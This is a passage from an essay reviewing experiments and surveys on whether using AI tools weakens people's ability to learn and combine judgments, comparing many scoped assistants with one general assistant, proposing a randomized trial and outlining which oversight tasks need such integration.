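The people who asked for answers did worst, and they also skipped more problems than the control group. Asking for answers may not have caused this, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been weaker or less motivated from the start. The results of the 37 people who ignored the AI suggest that the groups did differ in this way. Like the control group, they worked through every problem alone, but they solved 89 per cent of the last problems, compared with 77 per cent for the control group. The AI can hardly have caused that difference,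 so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, even though the short pretest had found no significant differences between the groups.

The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. The AI group answered the first five questions with GPT-5, and the control group answered them without it. On the last three questions, the AI group got 76 per cent right and the control group 89 per cent. The AI group skipped 8 per cent and the control group 1 per cent, with any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. This result supports the claim about giving up better than the second experiment does, although only 168 people remained in the analysis. Reading is also a little closer to the official's work than fractions are, because a reader has to relate statements in different parts of a text.

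Practice is a more likely explanation for the difference than people forgetting how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. The control group practised on a dozen problems and saw the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group did not practise at all. The AI group may also have found the last problems harder by comparison, as students in an earlier experiment did when they lost the printed aids on their maps. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that people used to getting answers within seconds find their own work slow. They tested everyone immediately, so the effect may have lasted for months or worn off within the hour.

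### School mathematics and programming

A trial in Turkish high schools gives more reason to blame missed practice. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had about a thousand students practise mathematics in 90-minute sessions. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutor, based on the same model, that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. The rest had no AI.

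The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. The students then took a mathematics exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI, and they didn't realize that they had learned less. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had never had AI. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) notes that the tutor's safeguards reduced the harm without giving students a clear advantage.

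Adults learning something new can miss practice in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz a few minutes later about the ideas they had just used, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and those without it averaged 67 per cent. Anthropic, the AI company that published the results, compares this difference to nearly two letter grades. The developers with the assistant did not finish significantly faster on average.

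The AI group did worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging (finding out why a program fails). Shen and Tamkin studied these skills because developers need them to supervise AI-written code. Debugging is also somewhat like what the official failed to do, since a programmer has to look for a fault in work that seems complete. But because the developers were new to the library, the experiment shows a mild form of never-skilling and provides no evidence that experienced programmers forget how to debug.

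In several other trials, people did better work with AI, but the trials found no clear effect on what they could do alone. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proofs in which researchers gave a random group of students early access to AI help. Their homework scores rose, but their scores on an exam without AI did not differ significantly from the other students' scores. In a trial with 117 students, Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved essays but made no significant difference to what students learned or could apply elsewhere. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that Karny and colleagues (2024) also saw people do better with AI but detected neither learning nor loss afterwards.

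Two more studies from the second half of 2026 looked at how people ask for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles. People asked a simulated assistant for help more often when each request cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who thought aloud while chatting with an AI system did better on later puzzles without it, and people who just asked it for what they wanted did worse. Both results fit the idea that people do worse later if the AI has done the reasoning for them. But they have the same weakness as the comparison among fraction solvers, because people who are bad at puzzles have more reason to ask for the answer.

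### Trials in which people learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got a different result when they studied 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT and other AI tools for this, but none could use AI on the tests that followed.

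Students who had been free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote somewhat better essays on a new question without any help. Both of these later differences could be due to chance (p = 0.07 and 0.08). Some students broke the rules in the first test, more of them in the AI group, which could account for about a fifth of the initial gain, but nobody did so a week later.

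Writing these essays is closer to combining judgments than solving fraction problems is. One question asked students to analyse the technical, economic and political barriers to carbon capture, decide which mattered most and defend their choice with evidence. To answer it well, a student has to weigh different kinds of considerations and commit to a conclusion, much as the official does.

The students may have gained because the experiment fixed how long they worked, so those with AI could not use it to finish early. They spent slightly less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and they most often asked ChatGPT to explain a concept. Only 9 per cent of the AI users had it do the work for them. Graders rated this group's first essays far above the control group's, by 1.5 standard deviations, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than anyone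 else's. The group had fewer than ten people, so this result is only suggestive.

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The average includes AI systems that researchers had built or restricted for teaching, so it may overstate the benefit of the chatbots that most people use. Even so, the positive average means that trials with harmful results, which attract more attention, do not represent the research as a whole.

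Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes the trial most like the official's situation, which took place at the University of Minnesota. The law professors Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz recruited about 100 law students, who had to combine five legal sources into one rule and show how its parts fit together. A randomly chosen half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for this task. Then, without AI, all the students answered closed-book questions about the sources and wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem.

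The AI group did better on the second memo, although the professors had expected it to do worse because its students would have thought less about the sources. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that the advantage disappears when the analysis accounts for the quality of each student's first memo. He concludes that the AI helped students understand the rule, which they then applied to the client's problem.

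The AI group may have written better second memos because they had better first memos to work from. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* mentions that the students could consult their first memo while writing the second. This would have helped the AI group even if they understood the law no better than the others. The closed-book questions are a better test of understanding, and for those the professors report only that AI did no harm.

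The students had also used Gemini under good conditions, with instructions to read the sources, check the AI's version against them and ask about anything unclear. The second memo didn't test whether they could combine sources without AI. To test that, the professors would have had to give them five new sources and no AI. Schwarcz still regards the long-term effect on lawyers' skills as a serious risk about which there are no data.

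Experience may also matter. Contractor and Reyes describe research by Autor and colleagues (2026), who found that using an AI drafting assistant improved the work senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. Senior lawyers may learn from a good draft because they can already see what makes it good. If so, AI poses less risk to the judgment of an official who has made planning decisions for twenty years than to that of a new official.

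### Accepting wrong answers

Some experiments that people cite as evidence of mental decline are about overreliance. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean accepting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people reasoning problems designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Many participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some problems and wrong on others.

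In the first of three experiments, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. People who used it also felt more confident, even after it had misled them. Paying them for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their results, but they still did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

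The comparison with people who had no chatbot shows that the chatbot caused many of these mistakes. But Shaw and Nave did not take the chatbot away and test the same people again, so their experiments don't show a lasting loss. Students in the Minnesota trial may also have relied too much on AI at the end. When they all revised their second memo with Gemini, the weaker memos improved but the stronger ones often got worse. The students whose memos got worse had shown in the previous hour that they could write a better one alone. Schwarcz suspects that they were tired and, with twenty minutes left, deferred to Gemini's wording.

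### Thirty months in Chinese schools

Trials this short cannot show how using AI every week for years affects people. In the longest study of that question, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) analysed up to 30 months of homework and closed-book exam records from 26,811 secondary-school students in a county in central China. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI. The researchers then compared each user's results before and after first use with those of students who had never used it.

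Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20 per cent. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 18 per cent lower in the college entrance exam and 24 per cent lower in the high-school entrance exam.

The entrance exams are relevant because they require students to combine what they have learned. Strömberg and colleagues give the example of a mathematics problem that draws on algebra, geometry and functions without indicating which method to use. But a student who never learned the geometry will fail that problem even if she is good at combining what she knows, so a low score doesn't show whether a student lacks the knowledge or the ability to combine it.

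These effects are very large. A fall of 20 per cent equals 1.4 standard deviations of students' average monthly scores, and the differences between students with and without AI in the Turkish and Middlebury trials were far smaller on that scale. The researchers could not assign AI at random, and a student who loses interest in school might start using AI and stop studying in the same month. They reply that users and non-users had nearly identical scores until the users started, and that only five students without AI ever had such a large drop. Scores also fell further among students who reported using AI for more hours per week.

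The homework time students saved was only about 5 or 6 per cent of their weekly study time, which seems too little to lower their marks by a fifth. Strömberg and colleagues think that the same students probably used AI for other schoolwork too, and that practice at home helps students learn more in class.

The entrance-exam results are less certain than the monthly ones. Each student took these exams only once or twice, so the researchers could not check whether users and non-users had been developing similarly. The estimates for two years of use also depend on students who started by mid-2023, when few of their classmates used AI, so these students may have been unusual. The average loss in the entrance exams was about 7 per cent across all students who had used AI for any length of time.

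The study also contains some encouraging evidence. Established users who spent as long on homework as students without AI got similar exam results. About four fifths of established users finished faster than even the quickest students without AI, which suggests that the AI was doing much of their homework. The loss after five months of use also shrank, from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent in June 2025. It shrank by about as much among a fixed group of early users, so students or their teachers may have been adapting. This would be unexpected if AI had permanently damaged the students' ability to learn.

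### When the AI is switched off at work

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. Many of the agents got an AI system that suggested replies during chats with customers, which they could use, change or ignore. The system occasionally went down, which let the economists see what agents had learned from it. During these outages, agents who had been using the system still dealt with problems faster than they had before it arrived.

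This suggests that the agents had learned from the AI. The company did not plan the outages as an experiment, and the chats during them may have differed from ordinary ones, but it seems unlikely that the agents could have kept their speed if the AI had weakened their skills. Customer support is a good setting for such learning because the same problems keep coming back, the AI shows the agent an answer she can remember, and she soon finds out whether it worked. The official has none of these advantages when she approves a flood barrier.

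The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from Poland, where doctors seem to have become worse at finding growths on their own after they started using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four centres, before and after the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards they used the AI for only some patients, and they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it.

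The drop has several other possible explanations. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* notes that the comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of anything else that changed over the same months. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find. The doctors may also have been more tired or hurried, since they did almost 1,400 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Or they may have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and searched less carefully without them. That would be an effect of the AI, but the habit might have faded after a few days without the tool, and nobody tested this.

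*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities, adds that the study covers one specialty and a kind of AI that only detects growths. The skill studied also differs from integration, because the doctor has to recognize something visible on a screen.

### Surveys and brain recordings

Surveys cover more kinds of work than the experiments do, but most rely on people's own reports of their thinking. Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers to describe times they had used generative AI. The workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves. Thinking less about a task may be sensible if the AI handles it well, and the researchers did not test how well the workers thought without it.

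The same workers said they spent less effort producing material and more effort checking the AI's answers and fitting them into their own work. If that is accurate, some people who use AI get more practice at parts of integration than before.

Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more reported less critical thinking. *When AI performs, what remains?* lists the study as correlational and notes that the published article has since been corrected. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) modelled the habits of 299 students in science and technology courses and linked trust in AI and routine use of it to less mental engagement. Both results are equally consistent with AI making people think less and with people who dislike hard thinking being quicker to use AI. A survey that measures use and thinking at the same time can't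 distinguish between these explanations.

In their experiment *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity while 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote anything from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT group also showed weaker connections between brain regions than the other groups.

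Someone who lets ChatGPT write her essay is doing less, so her brain should look different in those recordings even if it is unharmed. Newspapers often treated the difference as a sign of damage. To show a lasting change, researchers have to record people after they go back to working alone. Kosmyna and colleagues tried this in a fourth session, and former ChatGPT users again showed weaker connections, but only 18 people took part, and only about half of them had used ChatGPT in the earlier sessions. The failure to quote is more convincing, and it matches what happened to students who copied pictures without memorizing them.

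### How close the tests came to integration

The studies measured very different things once the AI was gone, and few of the tests asked people to combine anything.

| Study | What people did without AI | What they had to combine | Time since they started using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Solved fractions or answered reading questions | At most, statements within one text | Minutes |
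| Bastani and colleagues | Took a mathematics exam | Steps within one problem | Under two hours |
| Shen and Tamkin | Answered questions about new code | Parts of one program | Minutes |
| Contractor and Reyes | Took tests and wrote an essay | Considerations within one topic | A week |
| Minnesota Law | Applied a legal rule to a client's problem | A rule and a set of facts | About three hours |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Took school and entrance exams | Topics within one subject | Up to 30 months |
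| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Helped customers during outages | A customer's problem and known solutions | Months |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Looked for growths | Nothing comparable | Months |

In the two trials that came closest to testing integration, at Middlebury and Minnesota, the AI users did somewhat better than the others. This is mild evidence against the worry, at least for people who use AI to understand their material and then have to reason about it themselves. But in both trials the students could rely on sources that described the same thing. None of these studies tested the parts of integration in which the official failed, which were combining correct reports based on different assumptions and noticing that an important topic had been left out.

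Very few studies followed people for more than a few months. In a four-week study, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Rani and colleagues had people discuss claims with an AI system and judge whether they were true, a skill close to weighing reports. People judged the claims better with the AI's help, but their judgments before receiving help did not improve over the four weeks. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI went down. The AI may not be the reason, because people can also lose interest in a task they repeat for a month.

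*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that the harm from missed practice may appear only years later, because work done with AI hides it until then. The Chinese data are the only results here that cover such a period, but they come from teenagers who were still learning the material. They are therefore evidence of never-skilling (failing to learn a skill) rather than deskilling (losing one). The longest evidence on deskilling among experienced adults covers a few months each of colonoscopies and customer support. The doctors got worse, but the support agents did not.

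## Does it matter that there are many tools rather than one?

Nearly all the trials of AI use compared people who had one AI tool with people who had none. The official has five scoped assistants and combines their answers herself. She might lose her ability to combine judgments sooner than someone who uses one general assistant, or she might keep it longer. There are good arguments for both.

### Two opposite predictions

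What we can call the fragmentation prediction is that many tools are worse than one. Each tool takes some attention to run, and the official has to compare each new report with all the earlier ones. Five reports make ten pairs and ten reports make 45, so the work of comparing grows much faster than the number of tools. She would skim all five reports without understanding any of them well enough to see that everything depends on the height of the barrier. A general assistant would probably use the same height throughout, and it could explain how flood protection and cost both depend on it. Someone who reads such explanations for years might learn what to look for, much as senior patent lawyers seem to have learned from AI drafts.

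The practice prediction is that a general assistant weakens people's ability to combine judgments more than scoped assistants do, because it does the combining for them. An official with scoped assistants still combines their answers, while one with a general assistant reads a recommendation and approves it. Over ten years and a thousand decisions, the first official gets more practice at combining. The airline pilots whom Casner and his colleagues tested had the most trouble with the combining that the flight computer normally did for them, as the prediction would lead us to expect.

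*AI as Part of Self*, a position paper by Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), gives a reason to favour the practice prediction. They argue that earlier technologies automated procedural tasks, whereas AI automates the integrative reasoning on which expertise rests, an idea they take from Klein and Klein (2025). They contrast chatbots with search engines, which return a ranked list of sources that often disagree, so the user has to compare them and decide which to believe. A chatbot searches, evaluates and summarizes in one step, and the user sees only the result. People who get used to this may stop noticing where claims come from, and may eventually find it too much effort to go back to judging for themselves.

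If that is right, five scoped assistants are more like the search engine, since they leave the comparing to the user. But the argument rests on theory and on studies of other questions. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that claims about chatbots may not apply to narrow tools. The contrast with earlier technology is also too sharp, because flight computers and GPS were doing some integration long before chatbots.

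One prediction attributes the weakening to the number of tools, and the other to letting a tool combine the answers. In ordinary use, these two factors change together. An official who replaces five scoped assistants with one general assistant has fewer tools to manage, but she also stops combining the answers herself. Comparing her work before and after the switch couldn't show which of the two mattered.

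### Several advisors on the same question

Tsuchiya and Baba ran the most direct test of whether the number of AI advisors matters. They recruited 348 people in Japan, 260 of them for the main study. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three things: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event wanted to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisors, and then gave a final answer. Every advisor was right in 70 per cent of cases and gave a short explanation of its prediction. Participants had to pick out the facts an advisor had relied on, so they couldn't skip the advice.

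On their own, people were right 64 per cent of the time. On the income task, final accuracy was 73.7 per cent for people with three advisors and 70.6 per cent for those with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68 per cent with three advisors and 64 per cent with one. The number of advisors made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending, and people with five advisors did not do significantly better than those with one on any task.

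If the advisors' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 78 per cent of the time with three advisors and 84 per cent with five. But the advisors had all learned from the same cases, so they shared errors. The lack of improvement from three advisors to five therefore doesn't show that people couldn't handle five opinions.

Whether the advisors agreed made a large difference. The table shows what people with three advisors did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

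| Task | Switched to a correct majority: all three agreed | Switched to a correct majority: one dissented | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: all three agreed | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimity among the advisors increased overreliance. On the income task, people who had been right gave up their answer about four times out of five when all three advisors agreed on the wrong one. A single dissent helped many of them keep their correct answer, but it also made people less willing to accept good advice. Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them was usually a good choice.

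When five advisors split 4–1, people were still more accurate after the advice than before it. A 3–2 split brought no significant improvement on any task, and on two of the three it left people less confident. Tsuchiya and Baba think the near-even split confused people and overloaded them with information, which would support the fragmentation prediction. A simpler explanation is that the advice was worth less in those cases anyway, because the researchers did not assign the splits at random and advisors presumably split 3–2 on the harder cases. People with five advisors also didn't rate the advice as significantly more confusing than people with one did.

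The experiment also differs from the official's situation, because all the advisors answered the same question. It resembles asking five hydrology assistants for the same flood level. She could count votes or take an average of their answers, but she can't do either with a flood level and a legal opinion. For the other 88 participants, the researchers gave the advisors names, faces and a conversational tone, which made no difference to accuracy.

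People seem to combine separate answers when they get them. In an experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people on a university course played city managers. They forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme, then saw advice and revised their forecasts. In some rounds they saw two numbers, supposedly one from the city's AI system and one from a personal AI assistant. The researchers had chosen both numbers in advance.

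The final forecasts fitted a weighted average of people's own first forecast (0.35), the city's AI (0.37) and the personal AI (0.28). Someone who started at 400 and saw 500 from the city's AI and 600 from the personal AI would end at about 493. When people saw only one AI's forecast, they gave it a weight of 0.65 if it came from the city's AI and 0.55 if it came from the personal AI. Adding a second AI therefore seems to have mainly reduced the weight people gave the first, while they still gave their own forecast about a third of the weight. These estimates come from two rounds of each kind and have wide margins of error, and the same averages could arise if some people followed one source and others followed another.

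This gives some support to the practice prediction, which assumes that people who receive separate answers will do something with them. It is less clear whether they do it well. In later rounds, a plain average of the two AI numbers was off by 25.0, while people's final forecasts were off by 30.3. People got practice by combining the numbers themselves, but their forecasts were less accurate than a formula's, as were those of the experts Dawes wrote about.

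Liu and Sinchaisri also found that small obstacles kept people from consulting a second tool. In ten rounds, people could see the personal AI's number only if they typed a code. They obtained it in 51 per cent of rounds when the code had four characters, but in only 20 per cent when it had ten characters and they had eight seconds to type it. Twenty of the 69 people never obtained it. The codes got harder as the game went on, so boredom may explain part of the fall. Still, an official with five assistants available may often consult only two. She would then miss the other three's advice, and they would neither give her practice at combining judgments nor overload her.

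### A combined answer or its parts

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, came closer to comparing scoped tools with a general one. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw each car's photos and specifications and an AI system's overall verdict. Half also saw two more verdicts from the AI, one based only on the photos and one only on the specifications. Independent car experts had decided the right answers.

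The two partial verdicts agreed in half of the 16 cases and conflicted in the other half. The researchers chose the cases so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time in both halves. A conflict therefore didn't indicate whether the overall verdict was right, so any change in people's trust would be a reaction to the display itself.

| When the AI's overall verdict was | Saw only the overall verdict | Also saw the partial verdicts |
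|---|---|---|
| Right, share who followed it | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Wrong, share who overruled it | 41.9% | 35.8% |

Seeing the partial verdicts made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The effect came from cases where the partial verdicts agreed, which people apparently took as confirmation. When the partial verdicts conflicted, people decided much as they did when they could not see the conflict. Overall accuracy was about two percentage points higher when people saw the partial verdicts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People in every group were right 62 to 67 per cent of the time and would have done better by always accepting the AI's verdict.

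This is the best evidence against an assumption behind the practice prediction, that people will work on a disagreement once they can see it. The conflict was plain, with verdicts of "reasonable" and "overpriced" on the same screen, yet it changed little. The official's conflict over the height of the barrier is much harder to see. But Mishra and colleagues also gave everyone the overall verdict, so nobody had to reconcile the two partial ones. Someone given only the partial verdicts would have had to decide between them. The result suggests that adding partial answers to a general assistant's recommendation is a poor substitute for leaving the recommendation out, at least if the aim is to make people combine judgments.

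Written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent. People accepted correct verdicts more often, but how often they overruled wrong ones did not clearly change. So there was no sign that people learned from the explanations to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones.

### The "brain fry" survey

The experiments lasted about an hour, whereas many people now manage several AI tools all day. The figures that journalists quote most often about the effects come from a survey by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. BCG's researchers published the results in *Harvard Business Review* as *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026).

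Workers who used two AI tools at once rated their productivity higher than those who used one. The increase from two tools to three was smaller, and beyond three "productivity scores dipped", according to passages quoted by Big Medium. Workers whose AI use needed close oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. Rogelberg (2026) explains in *'AI brain fry' is real* that the researchers use "close oversight" to mean work such as reading and interpreting a language model's text. Letting an AI agent complete administrative tasks needs less oversight.

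The survey seems to support the fragmentation prediction, but it is weak evidence about causes. BCG asked each worker once and then compared different workers. Those who use four or more tools may have more demanding jobs, or may be trying many tools because their work is going badly. Workers also rated their own productivity rather than having it measured. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 per cent of AI users said yes when asked whether they had ever had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond their capacity. The question named AI as the cause, so people had to judge for themselves what had tired them. The published figures also don't separate scoped tools from general ones, so someone who puts the same question to three chatbots counts as using three tools.

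Even at face value, these results are evidence of overload and don't show that anyone lost an ability. A senior engineering manager said it was like having a dozen browser tabs open in the mind, but added that this thinking "wasn't broken, just noisy". A finance director could no longer tell whether a piece of work made sense, and had to wait until the next day to judge it. The director's judgment came back after a rest, which would not have happened if the skill had been lost.

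The extra mental effort could even support the practice prediction, since people who check several tools closely are doing part of the integration themselves, and practice is often tiring. The same survey found burnout scores 15 per cent lower among workers who used AI to replace routine tasks. That is a good reason to hand over routine work, but we can't infer from it which kind of AI use preserves a skill.

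### Switching between tasks and supervising machines

Long before people had AI tools, psychologists measured how much switching between tasks slows people down. Rogers and Monsell (1995) showed people pairs of characters and had them switch between classifying a letter and classifying a digit every second trial. People were slower on the trials where the task changed. More time to prepare reduced the delay but didn't remove it.

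A fraction of a second matters little to an official who has a week. In a more relevant study, Sophie Leroy (2009) had people move from a word puzzle to reading job applicants' résumés, and found that they did worse on the résumés if their thoughts were still on the puzzle. This happened more when they had left the puzzle unfinished. An official who leaves the hydrology report half understood to answer a question from the cost assistant may read the cost figures badly.

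But the change of subject causes this, and one long answer from a general assistant can also change the subject, such as from floods to costs to law. Using many tools makes the problem worse only if they interrupt the reader or if she has to adjust to a different layout each time. She can avoid much of that by reading the finished reports one after another.

Engineers have studied a related question, which is how many robots or drones one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) based their estimate on two times. The neglect time *N* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time *I* is how long the operator needs to put it back on course. While one robot has her attention, the others can run alone, so she can manage about

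*N*/*I* + 1

robots. If each robot runs for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of her time, she can manage 8/2 + 1 = 5.

That estimate is too high, because robots often have to wait for her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added the waiting time *W*, which changes the formula to *N*/(*I* + *W*) + 1. With 2 minutes of waiting, the operator in the example can manage only three robots. In their drone simulation, including the waits lowered the estimated number by up to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting happened because operators had lost track of the situation and didn't realize that a drone needed them.

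Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI agents that write software. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) uses Thomas Sheridan's older framework for supervising automated machines to describe how 19 experienced developers work with coding agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an interface for coordinating several such agents, which raised the average number of agents in the study from 2.3 to 3.3. The limit therefore depends partly on design, and a fixed rule such as "no more than three tools" would be hard to defend.

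The work on drones supports the fragmentation prediction in one respect, because it suggests that people lose track of the whole before they run out of time for the parts. The formula, however, assumes that the machines work independently. An operator can attend to one drone and forget the others, whereas the official has to compare what different assistants have assumed. That could make her limit lower than the formula implies, but it could also be higher because her reports, unlike drones, can safely be left overnight.

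### Why none of this settles what happens later

All these studies measured how people performed or felt while they had the advice, tools or machines. The two predictions are about what people can do afterwards, and performance during training can be a poor guide to that.

Shea and Morgan (1979) showed this with a simple motor skill. They taught people three patterns of arm movement. Some practised one pattern at a time, while others practised all three in mixed order. The mixed-order group was slower during practice but did better on a test ten days later. Moving between five assistants might similarly make the official slower today and better at comparing reports next year, or it might just tire her. Arm movements are too different from planning decisions for the experiment to show which.

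AI use can produce a similar mismatch. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who had AI help in a game finished with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, and people without it averaged 22. But among 97 of those who had help, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a rank correlation of −.31). Weaker players may have relied on the AI more, so this correlation doesn't show that the AI harmed anyone.

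No published study seems to have compared how well people combine judgments unaided after using many scoped assistants versus one general assistant. The fragmentation prediction has moderate support as a claim about overload while people are working. The practice prediction fits what happened to pilots and to students who let AI do their exercises, but nobody has tested it on people who work with several tools.

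### A trial that could decide between them

To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of tools separately from who does the combining. That takes four groups, with people assigned to them at random:

| Tools during training | Who combines the answers | Later unaided performance if fragmentation does the harm | Later unaided performance if lack of practice does the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
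| Five scoped assistants | The participant | Worse | Better |
| Five scoped assistants | A coordinating agent | Worse | Worse |
| One assistant that answers five questions separately | The participant | Better | Better |
| One general assistant | The assistant | Better | Worse |

Participants would decide on two planning proposals a week for twelve weeks. For each proposal, the researchers would write five short reports in advance, as Liu and Sinchaisri did with their numbers, so that everyone read the same text whichever tool appeared to have produced it. In the two groups where an AI system does the combining, participants would also get a recommendation. Six of the 24 proposals would contain a conflict between two reports, like the one over the height of the flood barrier. It would be reasonable to start with recommendations that point out three in four of these conflicts, since an AI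 that always did so might teach people what to look for, and one that never did would be unrealistically bad.

A random half of each group would learn after each decision whether they had missed anything. The rest would never find out, which is closer to the situation of an official who approves a flood barrier. If only those who got feedback improved, the practice prediction would need amending, because years of combining reports without feedback would teach people little.

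A fifth group would have no AI and no finished reports, and would write the five parts themselves from river data, price lists and planning rules. This would test whether people need to do some of the work on the parts to know which assumptions to compare. If this group did much better than people who combined finished reports, scoped assistants would be causing a loss even though they leave the combining to their users.

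A week after the training ended, everyone would take the same test without AI. They would get five memos by human experts on each of 20 new proposals. Eight proposals would have two memos that rest on conflicting assumptions, four would be missing an important topic, and the other eight would be sound. Participants would approve each proposal, refuse it or send it back. They would also write down their reasons, so that nobody got credit for refusing a bad plan by luck.

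The planning test includes sound proposals to identify people who object to everything. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out a similar problem in data from 289 medical students, whom Cabitza and Vicente tested after different forms of AI advice. On the cases that mattered, the right answer was always "positive", so students who had merely become readier to say "positive" would have seemed to have learned something. Researchers running the planning test should therefore report both the share of real conflicts that people found and the share of sound proposals in which they claimed to find one.

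Everyone should also take a similar test before random assignment, and the researchers should use only that test to exclude people who can't do the task, much as Liu and colleagues did in their second experiment on fractions. Repeating the final test after an hour's practice would show whether a poor score came from rustiness, and repeating it six months later would show whether any difference lasted.

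Such a trial would be affordable. Suppose the share of conflicts that people find has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They need about

2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 10² = 98

people on each side of a comparison. Each side consists of two of the four groups, so about 50 people per group are enough, or 250 with the fifth group. If a quarter drop out over the twelve weeks, the researchers have to recruit about 330. Detecting whether feedback matters more in one group than in another would take many more.

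The trial could detect deskilling in experienced officials or never-skilling in trainees, depending on who takes part. Trainees are the better choice for a first trial, because twelve weeks is a large share of their total practice and a tiny share of an experienced official's.

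## Which parts of oversight need a person who can combine judgments?

If AI tools weaken people's ability to combine judgments, the harm to oversight depends on how much oversight relies on that ability. Some parts need very little of it. An engineer can check a flood calculation without knowing what the barrier costs, and a smoke alarm rings without anyone weighing the evidence.

Oversight includes at least five tasks. To compare them, suppose the city also plans to let an AI system open and close the barrier's gates.

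| Task | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one output | Does the hydrology report use the latest survey of the riverbed? | Narrow expertise, or a fixed rule |
| Noticing that outputs conflict | Do the reports describe the same barrier? | A fixed rule for conflicts someone has foreseen, integration for the rest |
| Judging combined effects | What will the barrier and the city's housing plans do together? | Integration |
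| Deciding whether the aim is right | Should the city hold back the river or help people move away from it? | Integration, and the authority to choose between values |
| Stopping a system | Should an operator switch off the gate control? | A fixed rule if stopping is safe, integration if it is not |

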